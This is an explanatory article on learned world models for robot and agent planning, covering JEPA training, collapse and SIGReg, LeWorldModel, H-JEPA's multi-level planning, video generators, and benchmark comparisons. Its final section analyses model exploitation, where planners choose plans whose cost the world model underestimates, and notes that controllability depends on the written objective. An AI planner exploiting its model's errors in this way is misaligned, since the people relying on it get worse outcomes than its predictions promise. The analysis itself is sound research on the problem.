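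π0.5's score of 0% on this task isn't surprising, because an imitation policy needs demonstrations. The more informative comparison is with a version of the same system that reasoned in words but had no world model. It succeeded in 10% of 40 trials, and the full system in 65%. In three sets of simulated tasks, the world model raised success from about 40% to between 72% and 82%. These gains come from comparing predicted outcomes before acting, as LeCun proposes. But Gemini supplied the proposals and the judgement, so the result supports adding a world model to a present-day AI model more than it supports replacing one with the other.

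Zhang, Huang and Du also prove a version of the earlier argument about goals and situations. If the total amount of training data is fixed, an imitation learner's errors can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, while the errors of a planner that knows how to score each task don't grow with that number. But planning has the better guarantee only when there are very many tasks, and the number required rises with the fourth power of the task's length.

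All these experiments involved one arm and a few objects on a table. A complete task in *PILOT* took at most 12 movements. Nobody has shown in such a comparison that a planner can clear a dinner table, which is LeCun's example of what AI should be able to do.

### Planning time

V-JEPA 2's planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, testing 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds on one graphics processor. A pick-and-place task of 18 actions therefore took almost 5 minutes of planning, during which the robot stood still. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that predicts complete images. This took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, or more than an hour for the whole task, and the robot never placed an object successfully. DINO-WM took 53 seconds to plan a sequence. Liu and colleagues report that getting a suggestion from π0 took less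 than 0.2 seconds in their simulations.

A 16-second delay is acceptable when handling a cup, but not when driving. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 metres in that time, so it would be well past the snowy bend in LeCun's example before this planner decided to slow down.

A planner needs much less time when it starts from better guesses. On one of the real tasks in *PILOT*, the planner did best with about 10 seconds of planning when it started from π0's suggestions, compared with about 32 seconds when it started from random movements. In simulation, even a policy that succeeded in only 3% of medium-length Push-T tasks raised the planner's best success rate from about 34% to 48%. World Action Planner likewise did better with 6 candidates than an ordinary sampling planner with 16, even though the sampling planner could use the simulator as a perfect world model.

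Another way to save time is to change the world model. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence at once instead of step by step. Across four simulated tasks, it succeeded in 96.5% of cases and planned 2.4 times as fast as INTACT, a competing planner. It succeeded in 88% of cases in a new test where the agent must act before a deadline, and in 74% in one where conditions differ from those in training. These tasks are much simpler than driving, but the deadline test measures whether a plan arrives in time to be useful, which earlier tests did not.

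## What the world model should predict

V-JEPA 2 predicts only a latent representation of the image that the camera should see next, and its planner was much faster than one that used Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates the whole image. LeCun thinks world models should predict representations, because most of the detail in an image is irrelevant or unpredictable. Google and Nvidia are nevertheless building world models that generate video. A robot policy from October 2026 learned some foresight without predicting images or their representations.

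### Why predicted images blur

A world model that predicts pixels takes recent camera images and an action, and returns the next image. In the simplest version, developers train it to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual brightness of every pixel.

Suppose a robot nudges a ball that is balanced on a ridge, and the ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) if the ball ends up there and black (0) if it doesn't. If the model predicts a brightness of p, its average loss on this pixel is

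½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The average loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.25. Predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5. The same holds for the pixel on the right, so the best prediction is a grey ball on each side, which never happens. Predicting the average of the possible outcomes always minimises the expected squared loss, and averaging many different sharp images produces a blurred one.

Video generators avoid this by sampling one possible outcome. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images and train the network to remove a little of it. In LeCun and Manyika's interview, LeCun describes this as learning the direction from any noisy point back to realistic data. To predict, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the past images and the action. Different starting noise produces different sharp images, about half with the ball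 on the left and half with it on the right.

A token model divides the image into patches and represents each patch by one of a limited number of codes. It samples the codes one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the codes already sampled. Once it has sampled codes for a ball on the left, it gives almost no probability to codes for a second ball on the right.

A video generator can draw samples without computing a probability distribution over all possible frames, so LeCun's objection that nobody can compute that distribution doesn't rule out good video models. But planning with samples takes a lot of computation, because each sample shows only one possible future. With 300 candidate plans and 10 samples of each, the planner must generate 3,000 futures in every round of its search.

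### Leaving out what can't be predicted

LeCun argues that a world model should not be a detailed simulator. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which lets a physicist calculate a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount without tracking its molecules. He adds that quantum field theory could in principle describe a conversation, but that psychology is far more practical.

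A JEPA applies this idea to images. It takes the same inputs as a pixel model, an image x[t] and an action a[t], but returns a prediction of the next image's representation. An encoder E turns images into representations, a predictor P predicts the next one, and developers train both to minimise

L = ‖P(E(x[t]), a[t]) − E(x[t+1])‖²

If the encoder omits the leaves on a tree, the loss doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict how they move. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that a JEPA also has no reward model, so, unlike MuZero, it isn't tied to a single task.

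Most JEPAs also have trouble with the ball on the ridge, because they return a single prediction and use squared loss, which makes them average the possible outcomes. If the representation records where the ball is, the prediction with the lowest expected loss lies halfway between "left" and "right". The encoder can avoid this error by ignoring the ball, but then a planner can't use the model to stop the ball from falling off the table. Leaving out unpredictable details helps only when they don't matter. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a JEPA that predicts probabilities, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

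Another drawback, according to the survey, is that a JEPA's output isn't a readable image. Gemini could check World Action Planner's generated videos for collisions, but it couldn't have detected a collision from a JEPA's list of numbers without a decoder or another network trained to interpret them.

### Collapse and SIGReg

In a JEPA, the encoder produces the target that the predictor has to match, which allows a useless solution. Suppose the encoder returns the same list of numbers, c, for every image, and the predictor returns c for every action:

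E(x[t]) = E(x[t+1]) = c, and P(c, a[t]) = c

L = ‖c − c‖² = 0

A JEPA can achieve a perfect loss without learning anything if it gives every image the same representation. Researchers call this collapse. It makes planning impossible, because every predicted state is at distance zero from the goal and all actions look equally good. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way because its target comes from the camera. JEPAs can also collapse partially, so that their representations vary in only a few dimensions and lose much of the information in the image.

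DINO-WM and the V-JEPA 2 planner avoid collapse by using a pretrained, frozen encoder, which can't adapt to the physics of a new task. PLDM, a JEPA whose encoder and predictor learn together, needs a loss with seven terms and six adjustable weights. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

They propose a single additional loss called SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, which works as follows:

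1. Take the representations z of a batch of images.
2. Choose a random direction u and project each representation onto it, which gives one number per image, h = u · z.
3. Measure how far the distribution of these numbers is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Repeat this for many directions and average the results.

The measurement in step 3 uses the function φ(t), the average of e^(ith) over the batch, where i is the imaginary unit. For the bell curve, φ(t) equals e^(−t²/2), which falls towards zero as t grows. If the encoder has collapsed, every h is the same number and the size of φ(t) stays at 1. This mismatch gives a large loss, which training reduces by spreading the representations out. If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the representations must form a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in all dimensions.

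Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because developers often don't know what the representation will be used for. They prove that this shape minimises the error of simple predictors across a broad range of tasks. A cloud that is flat in one direction would work badly for a task that depends on that direction.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from an uneven cloud of representations. They also show that SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They built batches of 256 representations with 64 dimensions each, chosen to make SIGReg as low as possible while varying in only some of the dimensions. The test accepted every batch that varied in 48 dimensions and 90% of those that varied in 32. Larger batches helped the test detect the collapse, but checking more directions didn't. These results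 show that a low SIGReg loss doesn't prove that the encoder kept everything a planner needs. However, Das and Chaudhari worked on image recognition, so they haven't shown that a world model trained with SIGReg plans badly.

### LeWorldModel

In March 2026 Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a small world model directly from pixels, without a pretrained encoder. LeCun is one of the authors. The loss has only two terms:

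L_total = L + 0.1 · SIGReg

The model has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, to 192 numbers. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of four simulated tasks, using recordings that did not include rewards. Push-T had 20,000 recordings of expert attempts, which averaged 196 steps, and the other three tasks had 10,000 recordings each.

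The planner uses the cross-entropy method to test 300 action sequences per round, looking five predictions (25 steps) ahead. It finishes in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, mainly because DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens.

LeWorldModel beat both DINO-WM and PLDM on Push-T and on a task with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot, and both competitors beat LeWorldModel on the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian cloud. But they could read the agent's position from LeWorldModel's representation as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem may lie in the predictor or the planner instead.

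Maes and colleagues state three limits. The planner works only over short horizons because errors build up in longer rollouts, the recordings must cover the situations the agent will meet, and every recording needs action labels, which most video lacks. They also trained a decoder to turn the representations back into images. The images showed the layout of the scene but lost some detail, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. A robot needs that angle to insert a key, though not to push a cube.

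*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found LeWorldModel much weaker on a different set of tasks. It tested several world models on five simulated tasks, using the same planning method for all. Maes also co-authored this paper, so it isn't a hostile test.

| World model | Learns to generate or reconstruct images? | Pretrained encoder? | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (a token model) | Yes | No | 26% |
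| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 30% |
| LeWorldModel | No | No | 28% |
| DINO-WM | No | Yes | 62% |
| LaLa-World | No | Yes | 72% |

Models trained from scratch performed similarly whether or not they learned to produce images. Models with a pretrained encoder did more than twice as well. DINO-WM's advantage over DreamerV3 may therefore come largely from its encoder's pretraining on millions of images, and only partly from predicting representations.

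LeWorldModel also struggled with driving. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, found that it planned quickly but chose poor paths. DINO-WM chose better paths but took more than a minute per scene. Their own model keeps a pretrained encoder and compresses its output, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. It compares 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds. For goals about 20 metres away, the chosen path ended an average of 4.0 metres from the right place. Comparing 8,192 paths reduced the error to 2.8 metres, which is still most of the width of a traffic lane. The planner also received the real future camera image as its goal, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

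### Video generators and video-action models

Video generators can learn from almost any footage and show worlds that no engineer has programmed. Google's Genie 3 produced 24 frames a second and used details from up to a minute earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Its successor, announced in October, generates interactive worlds with sound in real time (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A session lasts about two minutes, twice as long as before, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026).

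*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift over time. Its hypothetical example is a visitor who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. A film-maker might not mind, but a robot planning to fetch a cup needs a world model that keeps the cup where it was.

Real-time generation is also slow for planning. One copy of such a model would take 25 minutes to test 300 five-second plans. A developer can run many copies at once, at added cost, or use the generator only for training, when nobody is waiting for the next action. Dreamer 4 uses its generator only for training, and its success in Minecraft is good evidence that generated worlds can be accurate enough to learn from, at least in a game with simple physics.

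Robot developers increasingly train one network to predict both video and actions. Zhu's introduction to world models explains why this is natural. If h is the history, a the next action and o the next observation, then one joint distribution p(a, o | h) contains three useful predictions:

- p(a | h) is a policy.
- p(o | h, a) is a world model.
- p(a | h, o) gives the action that would lead to a desired observation.

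The last of these is useful for video without action labels, because a network that has learned it can infer the missing actions.

Cosmos Policy is such a model. Its developers trained an Nvidia video generator to output robot movements together with future images. Song and colleagues tested an adapted version on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 97.3% of trials when trained from the video generator's weights and in 94.6% when trained from random weights. On the harder household tasks of RoboCasa, the figures were 56.0% and 53.8%, so learning from video helped only a little. Song and colleagues' own policy, which predicts representations instead of images, scored 97.7% on LIBERO and 57.3% on RoboCasa and ran about five times as fast.

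These robots carry out the movements that the network outputs without comparing alternatives, so they aren't planners. They may not even need to generate the video. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Fast-WAM, a robot model, that much of the benefit comes from predicting video during training rather than before each action. The same pattern appeared in Atari games, where the agent BBF learned faster by predicting future representations that it never used for planning.

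### Physics or appearance

A video can look realistic and still violate physical laws. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of simple shapes that moved and collided according to known laws. The generators predicted new videos accurately when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training data, but made large errors outside it. They seemed to follow the most similar training example, with colour mattering most to similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. Zhu and colleagues cite this work when they write that it remains unclear whether realistic video models reliably capture physical laws.

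The generators in that experiment were much smaller than today's, and they were trained on videos of moving objects that didn't show the effects of actions. Training on more varied combinations of shapes and movements also improved their predictions. So the results show that accurate predictions on familiar material are weak evidence that a video model has learned physics, but they don't show that video models can't learn it.

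The evidence for latent models isn't much stronger. Maes and colleagues altered a recording and measured LeWorldModel's prediction error. The error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. It rose less when the object changed colour, and that rise wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the model is more sensitive to position than to colour, which suits a planner, but the test covers only a small part of physics. Predicting representations doesn't guarantee learning the underlying laws either, and nobody has shown that a JEPA trained on Kang's videos would do better outside the range it was trained on.

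### Foresight from later actions

Yang and colleagues asked whether a robot policy could learn to look ahead without predicting future observations in any form. Their method, AdaPolicy, has the network output two things, the next block of movements and an updated internal state. During training, a second network has to predict the following block of movements from this internal state alone. The loss is

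L = L_now + γ · L_next

where L_now and L_next are the errors on the two blocks and γ is a weight between 0.5 and 0.8. The second network is a slowly changing copy of the first, so the main way to reduce L_next is to put useful information about the future into the internal state. Developers discard the second network after training, and the finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical policy and with a version that had to predict features of the future camera image, as a latent world model does. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

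| Tasks and image encoder | Next block only | Plus features of the future image | Plus the following block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MetaWorld tasks, DINOv3 | 67.8% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| 10 RoboTwin tasks, DINOv3 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| 10 RoboTwin tasks, Qwen3-VL | 55.2% | 61.0% | 61.8% |

Predicting later actions always worked best, though its lead over predicting features ranged from less than one percentage point to 12. On a real robot, AdaPolicy raised successes from 231 to 259 out of 300. It threaded a shoelace in 50% of attempts, up from 36%.

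The gain didn't come simply from outputting longer blocks. On MetaWorld, a policy that output 16 movements at once instead of 8 reached 74.3%, and one that output 24 fell to 60.4%. AdaPolicy's internal state also contained more information about the future. On a block-stacking task, a simple probe predicted an object's future position from that state with an average error of 9.5 pixels, compared with 15.8 for the ordinary policy.

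This is evidence against the idea that a robot must learn to predict observations to gain foresight. But the policy learned from demonstrations, in which good actions follow good actions, so its training did little to teach it what happens after a bad one. Yang and colleagues also tried using the policy as a world model, by having a planner choose actions whose predicted internal state was closest to a goal. The planner got within 5 centimetres of the target in 29.5% of trials, up from 17.8% with the ordinary policy, but it still failed in most trials. The evidence that predicting later actions improves a learned recipe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it provides a model to plan with.

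### A fair comparison

To find out which kind of world model is better for an agent, we should compare how often the agent succeeds when it acts, observes the result and acts again, with each model given the same data and computing power. We can't judge this from image quality. Equal computing power matters because it can change which model does better. On the cube task, DINO-WM narrowly beat LeWorldModel when both could plan for as long as they needed, but clearly lost when Maes and colleagues gave both the same amount of computation.

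Song and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They compared LaLa-World with a diffusion model called RAEv2, using the same training data, the same image encoder and predictors of about the same size, 0.8 billion parameters. Each trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors. LaLa-World's average planning score was 59.4%, compared with 48.0% for RAEv2. LaLa-World also planned 2.9 times as fast when RAEv2 used one denoising step per prediction, and 13.9 times as fast when it used five. LaLa-World's predictions led to better plans even though they sometimes looked worse than RAEv2's when turned into images.

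Both models predicted representations rather than pixels, however. RAEv2 generates the encoder's features by removing noise, so the experiment compared a single direct prediction with sampling. It also used mostly simulated tasks in which an action has one definite result, where the ability to represent several possible futures helps little.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared latent predictions with predictions of the raw input in a simple simulation of a moving point. The latent model held up better as the researchers added unpredictable noise to the observations and made the goals more distant, and its advantage was largest at 25 steps. This supports LeCun's argument about irrelevant detail, but the noise in this simulation really was irrelevant.

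A decisive test would use real robots and include events that are both unpredictable and important, such as a person who may or may not step into the robot's path. A latent model that averages the two possibilities could choose a bad plan, and a video generator that needs many samples could take too long to respond.

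## Long tasks and planning at several levels

Planning one small step at a time gets harder as tasks get longer, whatever the world model predicts. An agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 100 possible two-step plans and 10^20 possible 20-step plans. A computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check all the 20-step plans. The cross-entropy method tests only a few hundred plans per round, but as plans get longer, those few hundred are less likely to include one close to a good plan.

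Prediction errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose each step adds 1 millimetre of error and enlarges the existing error by 20%. After 16 steps, the predicted position is off by almost 9 centimetres, enough to miss a cup. Replanning corrects the starting point, but the planner still chooses its first action using the inaccurate predictions at the end of the rollout.

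LeCun's slides illustrate planning at several levels with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. If the trip takes 10 hours and the body needs 10 muscle commands a second, a complete plan has 360,000 steps, and nobody plans in that much detail. At the upper level, the goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, and the plan starts with a taxi to the airport. At the level below, the goal is to reduce the distance to the airport, and the plan starts with going down to the street. Each level sets subgoals for the next one down. The upper levels predict further ahead but in less detail, so the choice of airline doesn't depend on where the office chairs are.

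Subgoals make the search much smaller. Suppose a planner divides the 20 steps into four stretches of five and considers 10 broad options for each stretch. It compares 10^4 broad plans, then 10^5 detailed plans for each stretch, or 410,000 plans in total. The subgoals have to be good, because the detailed search only considers routes that pass through them.

### Two timescales, one representation

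HWM, the planner that beat π0.5 at placing boxes, used this idea. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes its two world models. The lower one predicts the effect of single actions, and the upper one predicts the effect of a macro-action, a short list of numbers that summarises a stretch of actions. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the lower planner's subgoal.

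Fewer predictions mean less accumulated error. On recordings of real robot arms, the lower model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, while the upper model needed one. The lower model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

The single-level planner never placed a cup or a box when it had only the final image. When the researchers added a hand-made image of the grasp as a subgoal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object, using the same world model. The model's predictions were therefore good enough, and the planner had failed because its search couldn't find a plan that involved grasping the object first.

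In Push-T, HWM reached 61% of the goals 75 steps away, compared with 17% for the single-level planner. Using a larger single-level model didn't have the same effect. For goals 50 steps away, a single-level model with 98 million parameters succeeded 35% of the time, while HWM, with 94 million, succeeded 78% of the time.

An extra level can also make a planner worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a finished LeWorldModel without retraining the lower one. For Push-T goals 50 steps away, success fell from 53% to 39%. Success rose to 73% when they used real future states from the recordings as subgoals, so the lower planner could follow good subgoals but the upper one chose bad ones. Success reached 64% when they kept the upper search close to macro-actions from the training data and followed the resulting subgoals in order without choosing new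 ones.

### How H-JEPA plans

HWM's upper model has to predict everything that the lower encoder records, including details that nobody could foresee several seconds ahead. In October 2026 LeCun and colleagues from AMI Labs and several universities presented *H-JEPA*, in which each level has its own representation. Level 1 is LeWorldModel. The encoder at each higher level turns the representation from the level below into a new one, and the predictor at that level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The researchers train all levels together, using SIGReg at each level to prevent collapse.

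With L levels, the top planner looks for the macro-actions that minimise

C_top = ‖ẑ_L[H] − g_L‖²

Here g_L is the goal image in the top level's representation, and ẑ_L[H] is the predicted state after H steps at that level. Each lower level k then minimises

C_k = ‖E_(k+1)(ẑ_k[2]) − z\*_(k+1)[1]‖²

The target z\*_(k+1)[1] is the first state predicted by the best plan from the level above. One step at that level lasts as long as two steps at level k, so the level-k planner uses its own second prediction, ẑ_k[2]. The encoder E_(k+1) converts that prediction into the upper level's representation, and the planner compares the result with the target. The lower planner can therefore reach the subgoal in any way, as long as the encoded result matches the target.

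In the AntMaze task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. One prediction covers 5 time steps at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. At the start of an attempt, level 3 plans 100 time steps ahead with five predictions, where level 1 would need 20. The first state level 3 predicts, 20 time steps away, becomes the subgoal for level 2. Level 2 plans towards it with two predictions, and the first predicted state, 10 time steps away, becomes the subgoal for level 1. Level 1 works out the commands for the robot's eight joints. The robot carries out 10 time steps of commands, and then all three levels plan again.

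### Results on four simulated tasks

The researchers trained three copies of each model and tested each copy on 50 attempts per task. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One level (LeWorldModel) | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with doors | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
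| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

In AntMaze, the gain from one level to three is far too large to be chance, but the drop from three to four could be. When Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained the models with the published settings for *WARP-JEPA*, four levels did slightly better than three. The success rates were 45%, 59% and 62% with two, three and four levels. The result also depends on luck in the search. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one trained model three times on the same AntMaze tasks. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 92% were solved in at least one run.

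The researchers think the failures in Push-T come from a shortage of data. Each training example must fit inside one recording, and the minimum length roughly doubles with each level, from 16 time steps for one level to 61 for three and 121 for four. Push-T recordings average only 125 steps, so the three-level model got 58% as many training examples as the single-level one, and the four-level model got 14%. Another explanation from Li and colleagues for the four-level failure is that a top-level step of 40 time steps is too coarse to capture when the agent touches the block.

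To test whether separate representations matter, the researchers built a version of HWM with the same code, data and training settings. This version beat the single-level planner on average in all four tasks, so planning at several timescales helps even without separate representations. H-JEPA did about as well as HWM in the four rooms and Push-T and moderately better with the cube. In AntMaze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM.

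One reason is that distance to the goal can be a better guide for planning at a higher level. In AntMaze's level-1 representation, nearly all distant places look equally far from the goal, so gradient descent can't tell which direction leads closer. At higher levels, the distance grows smoothly along the corridors. The researchers tested this in the four rooms by planning only at level 1 but measuring the distance to the goal in the level-3 representation. Success rose from 43% to 71%, still well below the full hierarchy's 96%. With the cube, the same change lowered success from 25% to 14%.

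This planning is slow. An AntMaze attempt with three levels of planning took 84 seconds, nearly all of it spent on gradient descent. Li and colleagues then trained small networks to generate candidate plans and used the unchanged world model mainly to choose among them. This cut the time per attempt to 6 seconds and raised success from 59% to 81%, much as π0's suggestions helped the planner in *PILOT*.

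### Which details the higher levels discard

LeCun expects higher levels to drop details they can't predict. The researchers checked this separately from planning by training probes on each level's representation. In AntMaze, the robot's position remained easy to recover at every level, while the positions of its legs became harder to recover higher up. The four rooms contain a distracting dot that jumps to a random place about every 35 time steps. The representations gradually lost information about the dot at higher levels but kept information about the agent.

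This didn't happen in Push-T, with the cube or on real robot recordings. In those, all the moving parts move at a similar pace, whereas the legs in AntMaze move back and forth many times while the body crosses the maze. The higher levels therefore seem to separate slow things from fast ones. This is useful only if the fast ones don't matter for the long-term plan, and some do, such as a glass slipping out of a gripper.

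An encoder can also discard information that matters. The real recordings come from Droid, where the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. The background barely changes within a recording, so it is the easiest thing to predict, and the encoder represented the background and left out the robot. The researchers fixed this by adding a loss that makes a network infer the robot's action from two successive representations, which requires recordings with action labels.

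### How far the results reach

All the successes in the table come from simulations with a fixed camera and background. The user also has to supply an image of the desired result, which is easy for a cube on a table but hard for "tidy the kitchen" if there is no photo of the kitchen when tidy.

To test H-JEPA on the Droid data, the researchers took 16 clips, each about seven seconds long, of people steering a robot arm to pick up and place objects. They measured how closely the planned path followed the person's, but no robot carried out the plans. Plans made with two levels followed the person's path more closely than plans made with one. When the researchers tried this measure on the simulated cube task, every attempt below a certain score failed, but so did most of those above it. A better score on Droid is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that the robot would have placed the object.

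Developers must also choose the number of levels before training, and the best number was three for the mazes but two for Push-T. The trip to Paris would need many more. If a step at level 1 covers a tenth of a second and each level doubles the step, a single step doesn't cover seven hours until level 19. Larger jumps between levels would reduce the number of levels but leave each lower planner with a longer search. The researchers suggest letting the upper levels learn from stretches of varying length, which would suit a trip where the walk to the street takes a minute and the flight takes most of the day.

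### Subgoals written in words

Language-model agents already divide long tasks into subgoals written in words. Codex can keep a list of intended steps, and π0.5 outputs the next subtask as text before it outputs movements. A coding agent asked to add online payments to a shop might list finding the checkout code, adding a form, writing tests and fixing whatever fails. It can split any item that turns out to be difficult, so nobody has to set the number of levels in advance. A written subgoal can also be a condition that no image shows, such as "all tests pass".

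H-JEPA chooses a subgoal by comparing the predicted results of many macro-actions. A language model can write a single list of steps based on what it has learned from human text about what usually works.

For software, this is often enough. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it, and a model's time horizon as the length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. Even in an updated set, METR (2026) found relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't complete.

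That is strong evidence against the idea that an agent needs a stack of learned world models for every long task. It is much weaker evidence about robots, which can't recover from a poor plan as easily as a coding agent can. Any current language model could write the subgoals in LeCun's example, such as taking a taxi to the airport. The smaller steps within them, such as opening the taxi door and getting in, are harder for a robot.

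A language model could therefore set the distant subgoals while a world model plans the movements. H-JEPA's developers want to link its upper levels to language, so that users can state a goal in words instead of supplying an image.

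## Errors in the model, objectives and guardrails

Adding levels shortens a planner's search, but at every level the planner still picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. That plan may be good, or it may only look good because the world model is wrong about it. Choosing plans that look good only because of such errors is called model exploitation, and it can get worse as a planner searches harder. Even an accurate world model isn't enough for safety, because a planner pursues whatever objective people have written for it. LeCun's claim that planning agents will be controllable therefore depends on the objective as well as the model.

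### Why more search finds more mistakes

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan a as

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

C_true is the cost the agent would actually incur by carrying out the plan, and ε is how much the model underestimates that cost. A planner can lower C_pred by finding a better plan, which lowers C_true, or by finding a plan whose cost the model underestimates more, which raises ε. The model's predictions alone don't show which has happened.

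Suppose a planner compares 100 plans whose true costs average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The model's prediction errors are random, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. If the true costs and the errors both follow bell curves, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will on average have a predicted cost of 65 and a true cost of 82, which is still better than picking a plan at random. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 30, the chosen plan will on average have a predicted cost of 21 and a true cost of 92.

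The model's errors tend to be larger for plans unlike anything in its training data. A model trained on recordings of careful people has no examples of a robot arm swinging a full cup at top speed, so it might wrongly predict that nothing spills. The error does no harm until a planner tests enough plans to reach that one.

Gradient descent can find such errors without testing many plans. Each update moves the actions in the direction

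−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε

The first term on the right lowers the true cost, and the second increases how far the model underestimates it. A small error can change steeply as the actions change, so the second term can be large even when the predictions are nearly right. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers can follow the gradient to find pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier mislabel a photograph.

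### Carrying out rival plans from the same state

Optimism is hard to measure on a real robot, because the robot can carry out only one plan from each situation. In a simulator, researchers can save the exact physical state, carry out a plan, restore the state and try another. Liu and colleagues did this with a finished three-level H-JEPA model in AntMaze, the four-legged robot's maze. They compared the model's prediction of the robot's final distance from its subgoal with the actual distance, measuring both in the model's representation.

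Across 720 starting states, the first 10 steps of gradient descent cut the true error of the plans from 25.3 to 23.0. The next 80 steps mostly lowered the predicted error, while the true error was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism, the gap between the true and predicted errors, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the model predicted an error of about 6.7 for plans whose true error was 23.4.

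The researchers then tested whether the model could tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 states, they carried out eight plans from each of three sources: gradient search, recorded actions from similar states, and a policy that had learned from the recordings to suggest actions for a given goal. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model put the eight plans in the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the right one.

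| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | How often the model picked the best of eight | True error of the plan it picked | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned policy | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model was no better than chance at judging the plans its own search had produced. This may be partly because eight finished searches give plans of similar quality, which are hard to rank. But that wouldn't explain why the model's optimism was about 14 times as high for searched plans as for the policy's.

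The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but choosing among them gave the worst results. Those actions started from similar places but often led somewhere other than the goal, so even the best of the eight might not be much use. A planner needs candidates that lead toward the goal and that the model can rank accurately. When Liu and colleagues used the model to choose among 100 candidates from the policy, the true error fell to 20.2, lower than gradient search reached at any point they measured.

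An optimistic model can make the planner choose the wrong plan only if its errors differ between plans. If it underestimates every plan's cost by 17, the order stays the same and the planner still picks the right one.

Exploitation at the upper levels can send the robot the wrong way. Liu and colleagues trained a probe to translate the top level's subgoals into positions in the maze. In failed attempts, 2.3% of the subgoals were inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful ones. The lower levels can't reach such a subgoal however well they plan.

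Results from *WARP-JEPA* suggest that the problem also occurs outside mazes. Li and colleagues had a two-level H-JEPA model predict the result of actions recorded in Push-T. The goal was a later image from the same recording, so a perfect model would have given those actions a cost near zero, but the median predicted cost was 215.0. Gradient search found actions with a predicted cost of 16.9 but completed only 42% of the tasks. A policy's suggestions had a predicted cost of 73.7 and completed 48%. With 150 tasks, the difference in success could be chance, but the search's much lower predicted cost did not give it a higher success rate.

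### Policies that propose and models that judge

CriticJEPA leaves the world model unchanged and replaces most of the search. At each level, a policy proposes complete plans, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner picks the one predicted to end nearest the goal. The policy learns from recordings without rewards. Each training example pairs a stretch of recorded actions with the state they reached, which is treated as the goal. The policy starts each proposal from different random numbers so that the proposals vary.

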